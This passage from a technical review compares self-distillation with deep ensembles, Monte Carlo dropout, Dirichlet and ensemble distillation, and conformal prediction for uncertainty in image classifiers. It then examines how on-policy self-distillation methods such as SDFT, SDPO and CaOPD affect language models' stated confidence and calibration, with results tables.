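Tests with other teachers support the theory. Lee and Chung trained students by five distillation methods, using one teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images and one that was uncertain. Average AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. Accuracy fell late in training by 7.2 points with the confident teacher, but by only 0.5 with the uncertain one. Across many public models, a teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness, whereas more robust teachers tended to produce less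 robust students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also links robust overfitting to overconfident teachers, and reduces it by reweighting individual training images.

These AutoAttack results support the explanation for self-distillation only indirectly, because they come from separately trained teachers that differ in more than their uncertainty. If the explanation is right, a self-teacher's average confidence matters less than whether its confidence stays low on the images its student cannot learn.

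## Can self-distillation replace ensembles and explicit uncertainty methods?

A self-distilled network runs once per image and gives one set of probabilities. Several other methods require more resources but provide something extra, such as a measure of how much different networks disagree or a guarantee about how often the answer is right. The hidden-ensemble theory doesn't show whether self-distillation can replace these methods, because its theorems concern only accuracy.

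### What the alternatives supply

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made ensembles a standard tool for estimating uncertainty. They train about five copies of a network on the full training set, each with its own random initialization and data order, and average the predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, going from one network to five lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and NLL from 0.96 to 0.81. Adding five more lowered them only to 18.7% and 0.79.

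They also trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Adding networks to the ensemble made its predictions less certain, which is appropriate for images of unknown classes. The networks disagreed most about letters that look unlike any digit, but they largely agreed about "I", which resembles a 1. An ensemble can therefore be wrong even when its members agree.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off different parts of the network on each pass, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during use and averages the predictions from several passes. In the test with letters, this method remained very confident about some of them, and adding passes reduced its confidence much less than adding networks reduced the ensemble's.

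A network can also output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, the type of distribution that Zhang and Sabuncu used as a prior. The network outputs a positive number a_c for each class c, and its predicted probability for that class is a_c divided by the sum of these numbers. A larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around the predicted probabilities, so a single pass gives both a prediction and a measure of how precise it is.

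Conformal prediction takes any trained network and returns a set of classes instead of one. Suppose the set should contain the true class at least 90% of the time, and the user has 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. The method works as follows:

1. For each of these images, subtract the network's probability for the true class from 1.
2. Take the 90th smallest of the 99 results, for example 0.85.
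3. For a new image, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

If the network gives a new image 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.10 for fox, conformal prediction gives the answer "cat or dog". The 90% guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated, but only on average over many images, and only if new images come from the same source as the held-out ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats conformal prediction as a complement to other methods. Self-distillation offers no such guarantee, but a user can apply conformal prediction to a self-distilled network.

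### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A network can be unsure because the input is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. The first kind of doubt is data uncertainty, and more training examples do not remove it. The second is knowledge uncertainty, which more examples can reduce. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, separate the two by measuring disagreement within an ensemble:

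- **Total uncertainty:** the entropy of the average prediction
- **Data uncertainty:** the average entropy of the individual predictions
- **Knowledge uncertainty:** total uncertainty minus data uncertainty

Suppose four networks have learned to distinguish cats from dogs. One test image is a badly blurred pet, and the other is a fox.

| Image | Each network's probability for "cat" | Average | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
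|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

All four networks are uncertain about the blurred pet. Each is confident about the fox, but their predictions conflict. A single softmax network that exactly matched the ensemble's average would output 0.50 for both images, and no temperature could separate them. The difference matters because the pet needs a sharper photograph, while the fox needs new training data or a label that the network does not have.

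PS-KD and CS-KD have the same limitation. Their soft targets can make a network's total uncertainty more accurate, but the network still outputs only one probability per class, which doesn't show how much different models would disagree.

Gillis and Trappenberg call this division a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, the pet in a small, blurred photograph may be ambiguous to a network given only that photograph but clear to one given the full-resolution original.

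### One PS-KD network against three ordinary ones

For total uncertainty, self-distillation can compete with an ensemble. Kim and colleagues averaged the three networks from each of their CIFAR-100 experiments, so one PS-KD network can be compared with an ensemble of three ordinary networks. The table shows error rates and ECE in percent, with the figures for one PS-KD network averaged over three runs.

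| Network | Error, one PS-KD | Error, three ordinary | Error, three PS-KD | ECE, one PS-KD | ECE, three ordinary | ECE, three PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.82 | 21.36 | 18.79 | 1.77 | 4.29 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.43 | 18.27 | 17.26 | 6.92 | 4.01 | 2.15 |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.73 | 17.09 | 16.25 | 3.71 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 17.28 | 16.72 | 15.99 | 9.15 | 3.78 | 11.1 |
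| PyramidNet | 15.49 | 14.58 | 14.11 | 1.83 | 2.63 | 2.79 |

The ensemble had a lower error rate than a single PS-KD network on four of the five architectures and a lower ECE on three. On ResNet-18, the single network did better on both measures, with a third of the computation at inference. On DenseNet-121, the ensemble did better on both. On PyramidNet, the ensemble was more accurate, but the single network was better calibrated.

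The ensemble also ranked its predictions better by confidence on every network except ResNet-18. On DenseNet-121, for example, its AURC was 0.039, against 0.046 for PS-KD. PS-KD had lower NLL on ResNet-18 and PyramidNet, the ensemble had lower NLL on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-29, and they tied on ResNet-101.

The strong result on ResNet-18 is partly due to the final alpha of 0.8, which Kim and colleagues had chosen using that network. None of the models used post-hoc temperature scaling. It would probably have reduced the differences in ECE, but not in error rate, where the ensembles had the clearer advantage.

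Users with enough computing power can combine self-distillation with an ensemble. Averaging three PS-KD networks gave a lower error rate than averaging three ordinary ones in every case, by between 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. However, averaging removed a smaller share of a single network's errors with PS-KD for all five designs: between 7% and 13%, compared with between 10% and 15% for ordinary networks. The PS-KD networks may therefore make somewhat more similar mistakes, although Kim and colleagues conclude that PS-KD does not reduce the diversity of independently trained networks.

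### Why averaging can make calibration worse

Averaging three PS-KD ResNet-18s made the predictions more accurate but raised ECE from 1.77% to 5.12%, because averaging lowers confidence. Suppose two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.80, while a third gives "dog" 0.70 and "cat" 0.30. Their average confidence is 0.77, but the ensemble predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.63. An ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the most likely class.

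Accuracy usually rises as confidence falls, and both changes reduce overconfidence. Averaging therefore improves the calibration of overconfident networks. Three ordinary ResNet-18s averaged together had an ECE of 4.29%, against 11.84% for one. If a network is already well calibrated, the same changes make it underconfident. Averaging raised the accuracy of the PS-KD ResNet-18 by two points. If its average confidence had matched its accuracy beforehand, a three-point fall in confidence would be enough to explain an ECE of about 5%.

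Adding networks to an ensemble can raise both its accuracy and its calibration error. Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, averaged the predictions of 5, 10 and 20 ordinary networks on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.1% and then 80.3%, while ECE rose from 1.44% to 1.91% and then 2.19%. They attribute the rise in ECE to underconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct after averaging.

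That correction may be a mistake if the inputs are likely to change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* found that calibrating each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift than calibrating the average. One likely reason is that networks tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar data, so an ensemble that is slightly underconfident on familiar data has some margin before it becomes overconfident. The study also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

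### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation can remove the need to run an ensemble, but the ordinary method trains the student only on the ensemble's average prediction. In the example above, the student would have the same target for the blurred pet and the fox. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) notes that such a student can capture the ensemble's total uncertainty but not its diversity.

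Malinin and colleagues therefore train a student to output a Dirichlet distribution. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of every network's prediction under that distribution, so the student has to learn both the average of the predictions and how widely they vary. The more the networks disagree, the wider the best-fitting Dirichlet is.

Early in training, the student's distribution lies around the middle of the range of possible probabilities, while the ensemble's predictions for training images often put almost all the probability on one class. The two hardly overlap, which makes the loss hard to minimise. Malinin and colleagues bring the two closer by starting with a high temperature, then gradually lower it to 1.

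The other problem is that networks disagree less about images they trained on than about new ones, so the training images give the student few examples of disagreement. In an experiment with artificial data, the student wrongly showed low knowledge uncertainty in some regions far from the training points. Malinin and colleagues corrected this by also training the student on the ensemble's predictions for points in those regions.

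They then distilled an ensemble of 100 VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The extra images came from CIFAR-10. The table shows error, ECE, and the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from photographs of scenes. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and higher is better.

| Model | Error | ECE | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30.4% | 9.3% | 75.6% | Not available |
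| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3% | 1.2% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 28.0% | 8.2% | 73.8% | Not available |
| Ordinary distillation, extra images | 28.2% | 1.9% | 80.6% | Not available |
| Dirichlet distillation | 27.9% | 4.9% | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| Dirichlet distillation, extra images | 28.0% | 5.6% | 83.6% | 86.5% |

Ordinary distillation kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but very little of its gain in calibration, and the resulting student was worse than a single ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images. Dirichlet distillation recovered much of the ensemble's detection ability. The extra images were almost as important. With them, even the ordinary student's detection score rose from 73.8% to 80.6%, and its ECE fell to 1.9%. A student apparently needs to see unfamiliar images in training to learn how an ensemble responds to them.

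### Self-distribution distillation

Distilling an ensemble still requires someone to train the ensemble. Fathullah and Gales avoid this by letting one network produce a varied set of predictions and learn their distribution at the same time. Their method, self-distribution distillation (S2D), works as follows for each training image:

1. Run the image through every layer except the last to extract its features.
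2. Make several copies of the features and multiply their values by random noise that averages 1. The last layer turns each noisy copy into a prediction, and together these predictions are the teacher.
3. Run the original features through the same last layer. The exponentials of the resulting logits are the parameters of the student's Dirichlet distribution.
4. Soften the teacher's predictions with a temperature of 1.5, find the Dirichlet that fits them best, and treat it as a fixed target.
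5. Update the weights to move the teacher's predictions towards the label and the student's Dirichlet towards the target.

The loss is:

average cross-entropy(label, teacher's predictions) + mu × KL(fitted Dirichlet, student's Dirichlet)

The weight mu is 0.000128. Teacher and student share all their weights, so the network has no more parameters than an ordinary one. Training only adds fitting the Dirichlet and running the last layer several times. At inference, the noise is off and one pass is enough.

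The extra information comes from the overall level of the logits, which a softmax ignores. Adding the same number to every logit changes the Dirichlet but not the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give Dirichlet parameters of 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, while logits of 1, −1 and −2 give 2.7, 0.37 and 0.14. Both sets give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, but the standard deviation of the first probability is about 0.04 with the first set and 0.18 with the second. S2D trains the overall level of the logits to reflect how much the noisy predictions vary.

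Fathullah and Gales tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a 100-layer DenseNet. The table shows results without data augmentation. AUROC measures how well total uncertainty distinguishes CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers. The last column shows the time per image.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.6% | 1.11 | 11.95% | 81.8% | 2.3 ms |
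| S2D | 75.7% | 0.87 | 2.54% | 86.0% | 2.3 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 75.6% | 0.94 | 6.67% | 81.6% | 11.5 ms |
| Five ordinary networks | 79.3% | 0.76 | 1.44% | 87.2% | 11.5 ms |
| Five ordinary networks, distilled into one | 77.9% | 0.91 | 10.36% | 79.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Five S2D networks | 79.7% | 0.73 | 5.48% | 89.9% | 11.5 ms |
| Five S2D networks, distilled into one | 77.5% | 0.77 | 1.39% | 85.3% | 2.4 ms |

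A single S2D network achieved about 90% of the ensemble's reduction in ECE and two thirds of its reduction in NLL, but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy. It beat Monte Carlo dropout on NLL, ECE and detection while running five times as fast. Averaging five S2D networks raised ECE from 2.54% to 5.48%, the same effect as with PS-KD.

The distilled ensemble in the fifth row learned only the average prediction. Fathullah and Gales could not use Malinin and colleagues' Dirichlet method here, because DenseNets are so confident about their training images that the distillation became unstable. For the last row, they trained a student on five S2D networks to predict a distribution over Dirichlet distributions. The student matched the ordinary ensemble's NLL and ECE at about a fifth of the running time, but this approach requires training the five networks first.

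S2D's low ECE may come largely from the temperature of 1.5 in step 4, and Fathullah and Gales did not compare S2D with an ordinary network after temperature scaling. The gain of about four points in detecting house numbers is smaller than the variation between runs of the ordinary network. On WideResNet, a much larger network, most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 74.2%, ECE worsened from 5.26% to 5.48%, and AUROC on house numbers stayed at 81.6%. An ensemble of five WideResNets reached 77.1% accuracy.

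The estimates of knowledge uncertainty are also not always the best signal of an unfamiliar image, although they should be. For house numbers, S2D's AUROC was 81.2% with knowledge uncertainty and 87.7% with data uncertainty. The DenseNet ensemble had the same problem, with 85.0% and 86.8%, and increasing it to 20 networks did not help. On a set of cropped photographs, however, knowledge uncertainty was S2D's best signal, with an AUROC of 86.4%.

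### Ensembles when the inputs change

The strongest argument for ensembles comes from tests on changed inputs. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The table shows the median and upper-quartile ECE across the distorted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
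|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 128 passes | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had nearly as low an ECE as the ensemble for the typical distortion, but a much higher one for severe distortions. A temperature fitted on clean images stays the same when the images change, whereas disagreement between networks can grow. Ovadia and colleagues also tested single networks with twice as many filters, which were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage does not come simply from its size.

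Ensembles are not always the best-calibrated method. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some input values in a model that predicts ad clicks, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for an ordinary network and 0.085 for Monte Carlo dropout.

Ensembles can also remain badly calibrated under severe shift. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images and under the most severe distortions. The ensemble was the best method they tested, but its ECE rose from 0.007 on clean images to 0.206 on distorted ones, where its accuracy was about 57%. A single network's ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323.

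They mainly studied BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by building every member from one shared set of weights, with small adjustments for each. Its ECE on the distorted images was 0.308, hardly better than a single network's, and its members gave nearly identical predictions. Earlier work got better results with larger networks and longer training, but the finding is still a warning for S2D, whose teacher predictions all come from the same weights and differ only through noise before the last layer.

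The advantage of ensembles also holds for natural changes in the data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* covers changes such as new medical scanners and geographic locations. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever other calibration method the researchers used. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad collections of data.

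*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports less favourable results for classifiers of satellite images under simulated cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence.

None of these tests on shifted data includes a self-distilled network, so they cannot show how one would compare with an ensemble. There is reason to expect it to do worse, because it learns its confidence from soft targets for training images, and nothing in those targets shows how it should respond to heavy cloud or a new scanner. The distillation experiments by Malinin and colleagues also suggest this, since their students needed extra images to reproduce the ensemble's behaviour on unfamiliar data.

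### What each method costs

The best choice depends partly on whether training or prediction takes more computation. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation as a single network at both stages, although separate computers can run the networks in parallel. Distilling the ensemble adds another training run but reduces the computation for every later prediction, which is worthwhile for a system that handles millions of images. PS-KD and S2D need little computation at both stages, so they suit users who don't have the resources for several training runs.

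| Method | Training cost | Cost in use | Uncertainty supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | One run, plus a quick fit on held-out data | One pass | Total only |
| PS-KD | One run, plus one forward pass per step or stored predictions | One pass | Total only |
| S2D | One run, plus extra passes through the last layer and a Dirichlet fit | One pass | Total, data and knowledge |
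| Monte Carlo dropout | About one run | One pass per sample, often five or more | Total, data and knowledge |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five runs | Five passes and five times the storage | Total, data and knowledge |
| Ensemble of five, ordinary distillation | Five runs, plus one for the student | One pass | Total only |
| Ensemble of five, Dirichlet distillation | Five runs, plus one for the student | One pass | Total, data and knowledge |
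| Conformal prediction | No further training, but needs held-out labelled data | Same as the underlying network | A set of classes with guaranteed average coverage on similar data |

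## When a language model's teacher has seen the answer

The image classifiers in the earlier sections learn from teachers that have no more information than they do. In many language-model methods of 2026, the teacher is the same model as the student, but it also sees something the student does not, such as a worked solution or an error message. Researchers call this extra information privileged context, because the deployed model never gets it. Privileged context answers part of the sceptic's objection, since the soft targets can contain facts the model did not know. But it also creates a new problem, because a teacher that can see the solution has good reason to be confident, while the student has to answer without it.

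### How a model scores its own answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. On-policy self-distillation uses these probabilities as soft targets:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question, the privileged context and the student's answer. It writes nothing itself, but at each position in the answer it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
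3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. No gradient passes through the teacher.

"On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student, so the student gets targets for the situations its own mistakes lead to. Let x be the question, z the privileged context and y_<t the part of the answer before position t. The loss is:

sum over t of KL(student's prediction given x and y_<t, teacher's prediction given x, z and y_<t)

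Suppose the student has generated "the reaction releases" and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "gas" and 0.3 to "heat" as the next word. The teacher, whose input includes the solution, assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03. There is no separate label loss, so alpha is 1 and the correct answer affects training only through the teacher's input.

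This order, with the student's prediction first, gives the "reverse" KL divergence, which mainly penalises the student for assigning too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The "forward" version puts the teacher's prediction first and mainly penalises the student for assigning too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

### SDFT and SDPO

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the method to teach a model new skills without making it forget old ones. In their version, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher sees an expert's answer to the question, followed by an instruction to write its own response. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The theory behind SDFT uses the reverse divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the forward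 divergence.

They first checked that the teacher was worth copying. On tasks that require choosing the right software tool, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown the expert's answer. The reasoning was also valid in the 50 teacher responses they read. The teacher's predictions stayed closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than did those of a model fine-tuned directly on the experts' answers (1.26).

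*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which works without an expert. The student makes several attempts at each question, and a program checks them. The teacher then sees a successful attempt, if there is one, or feedback such as an error message.

The usual alternative is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question. It then pushes every token in the attempt up or down equally. SDPO pushes each token by log(teacher's probability / student's probability), which in the example above is −1.95 for "gas" and +1.10 for "heat". This means it can correct the faulty step without changing the rest. Across science and tool-use tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 66.6% for GRPO. On programming problems, it reached 48.8%,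 against 41.2%.

A closely related method, OPSD, gives the teacher a full worked solution and keeps the teacher's weights fixed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, reports that one training step takes 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO. OPSD compensates by needing fewer steps.

### Why confidence might not transfer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, ask a model to end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The loss also covers this statement, so the student learns to copy the teacher's stated confidence along with its reasoning. The researchers argue in three propositions that this method cannot work.

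Let R be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Let μ(x) be the model's chance of answering correctly given only the question x, and μ_T(x, z) its chance when it is also given the privileged context z. Suppose that for some question μ is 0.40, and that μ_T is 0.95 when z is the solution.

The first proposition concerns missing information. If the context reveals anything about R that the question does not, no function of the question alone can always equal μ_T. The best guess under squared error is μ(x), and it still has an average error of:

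E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0

This assumes that the effects of different contexts average out to μ(x). For example, 40% of contexts might be good hints that raise success to 0.95, while the other 60% are misleading hints that lower it to about 0.03. A student that cannot see the hint does best by outputting 0.40, with a mean squared error of about 0.20.

According to the second proposition, the context also makes the teacher's predictions sharper. If A is the reasoning the model writes and H is entropy, then:

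H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

The last term is the information that the context gives about the reasoning, so the teacher's entropy is lower whenever this term is positive. If the model has one right and one wrong line of reasoning to choose from, seeing the solution lowers its entropy from 0.67 to 0.20. A student that matches the teacher's sharper prediction becomes more certain without having seen the solution.

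The third proposition is about selection. In training, the contexts are not a mixture of good and bad hints, because developers choose ones that help. The average of μ_T is therefore above μ:

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0

In the example, the difference is 0.55. If the student learns to state a confidence of 0.95 but still succeeds 40% of the time, the mean squared error of its confidence is 0.54, compared with 0.24 if it stated 0.40. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) makes the related argument that matching a teacher with hidden information is ill-posed, and that it can leak that information into the student's answers and make long training runs unstable.

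The propositions do not show that distillation worsens overconfidence. Suppose the original model had a confidence of 0.90 and a success rate of 40%, a gap of 50 points. If distillation raises its confidence to 0.95 and its success rate to 60%, the gap shrinks to 35 points.

μ_T also doesn't match what happens in training, because it is the success rate of answers the teacher would write itself, while in training the teacher states its confidence at the end of the *student's* answer. An ideal teacher that sees the solution would assign a confidence of 1 to the 40% of student answers that are right and 0 to the 60% that are wrong. Its average confidence would be 0.40, with no upward bias. Overconfidence arises only if the teacher fails to check the student's answer against the solution.

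Teachers often fail at this. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave Qwen3 models of three sizes partial solutions to maths problems and asked whether each was correct so far. Even when given the full solution, the models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the flawed partial solutions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SelFusion*, found a similar problem in a language model that fills in hidden words. When given more of the surrounding text, the model became more confident even in words it got wrong.

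The wording of the prompt may matter too. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' SDFT experiments, the expert's answer in the teacher's prompt ended with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher could have copied that number without estimating its own confidence.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested SDFT and SDPO on chemistry questions and tool use, with two models of about eight billion parameters. The table compares each original model with the distilled one. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so higher is better.

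| Model and task | Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 31.0% → 49.1% | 0.897 → 0.972 | 58.7 → 48.1 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDPO | 31.0% → 80.6% | 0.897 → 0.935 | 58.7 → 12.9 | 0.307 → 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 64.7% → 67.6% | 0.971 → 0.996 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDPO | 64.7% → 66.2% | 0.971 → 0.973 | 32.4 → 31.1 | 0.396 → 0.504 |
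| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 33.8% → 45.2% | 0.831 → 0.882 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDPO | 33.8% → 63.0% | 0.831 → 0.949 | 49.3 → 31.9 | 0.488 → 0.505 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 54.4% → 67.6% | 0.911 → 0.981 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.351 → 0.503 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDPO | 54.4% → 68.0% | 0.911 → 0.985 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.351 → 0.494 |

Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence gap shrank every time. ECE also fell every time. Zhang, Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence. Their results support the weaker claim that distillation raises confidence whether or not the increase is warranted, and leaves the models badly overconfident.

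Their GRPO results also make it doubtful that privileged context is the main cause. SDPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four comparisons, even though GRPO has no teacher that sees the answer. On tool use with Qwen3-8B, for example, ECE was 0.298 with SDPO and 0.304 with GRPO.

The clearest harm was to discrimination. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B stated a confidence close to 1 almost every time, and its ranking score fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Ties count as zero in this score, so a model that always states 1.0 scores 0, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. Even so, Qwen3-8B's AUROC after SDFT could be at most 0.54, barely better than chance. In contrast, Olmo-3-7B's ranking score on the same task rose from 0.351 to 0.503.

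In a later paper from the same group, *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues also found some evidence against growing overconfidence. During SDPO training, they asked the model to predict whether each of its answers would succeed. The share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures fell from 75.3% to 34.2% on science questions and from 77.7% to 40.7% on tool use. Higher accuracy could explain these declines without any improvement in self-knowledge, since even a model that always predicts success will be wrong less often as its accuracy rises.

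### CaOPD: copying the reasoning but not the confidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), replaces the confidence that the student would copy with its measured success rate:

1. The student answers a question K times, normally eight, without privileged context.
2. A program checks the answers. If three of the eight are right, the measured success rate is 0.375.
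3. The student writes an answer for training, and CaOPD overwrites the stated confidence with 0.375.
4. CaOPD also writes 0.375 over the confidence in the teacher's context.
5. Training uses the usual per-token loss on the revised answer.

The student writes its reasoning before it states its confidence, so it still learns the reasoning from a teacher that has seen the solution. The targets for the reasoning stay almost the same as before, although the teacher's context now contains a different number. Training repeats the measurement as the student improves, which keeps the confidence target up to date.

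The next table shows the change when CaOPD is added to each method. A negative gap means underconfidence.

| Model and task | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence gap (points) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 12.9 → −3.3 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
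| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 31.1 → −5.7 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 31.9 → 22.7 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
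| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 30.5 → 11.0 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

CaOPD improved both ECE and ranking in every case. Accuracy changed by at most a point in five cases and rose by 3 to 5 points in the other three. Calibration was still far from perfect. With SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B's average gap between confidence and accuracy almost disappeared, but its ECE was 0.228, so it must have been overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others.

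Reinforcement learning can also target calibration by penalizing inaccurate confidence in the reward. One such method, RLCR, gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.143 on science questions, almost the same as CaOPD with SDPO, but an accuracy of only 65.8%. Most of CaOPD's accuracy advantage comes from SDPO, which reached 80.6% by itself. Zhang, Peng and colleagues did not compare CaOPD with a correction fitted after training. Such a correction could replace a stated confidence of 1.0 with the accuracy observed among answers with that confidence, but it could not distinguish between those answers.

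CaOPD gives every answer to the same question the same confidence target. If the model gets three of eight attempts right, its right and wrong answers to that question all have a target of 0.375. CaOPD can therefore teach a model which questions are hard for it, but not which of its answers to the same question are wrong. A later section covers methods that derive confidence targets from the model's internal activity.

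The number of attempts also affects the result. With one attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1. The model was still overconfident with up to four attempts, and using more than eight brought little further benefit.

SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so adding CaOPD takes almost no extra computation. Adding it to SDFT requires generating eight extra answers per training question. After training, the model outputs its confidence in the same pass as its answer, whereas measuring agreement among eight answers would take eight passes.

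If no program can check the answers, CaOPD can count how many agree with an answer the teacher writes using the privileged context. This worked nearly as well with SDFT on Qwen3-8B, giving an ECE of 0.271 rather than 0.266 on science questions and 0.240 rather than 0.228 on tool use.

### New tasks and continued training

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also trained models on one task and tested them on the other. In a further experiment, they trained models on both tasks in turn and tested them on the second. Each entry in the table gives the result with SDFT alone, then with CaOPD added.

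| Model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE | Overconfidence gap (points) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | Science | 0.599 → 0.358 | 59.4 → −10.9 | 0.353 → 0.348 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Tool use | Science | 0.574 → 0.371 | 57.4 → 37.1 | 0.287 → 0.411 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | Tool use | 0.329 → 0.307 | 32.9 → 30.7 | 0.166 → 0.332 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Science | Tool use | 0.381 → 0.320 | 37.2 → 32.0 | 0.360 → 0.428 |
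| Qwen3-8B | Tool use, then science | Science | 0.513 → 0.126 | 50.6 → −4.8 | 0.230 → 0.662 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Tool use, then science | Science | 0.500 → 0.147 | 49.7 → 3.4 | 0.262 → 0.459 |
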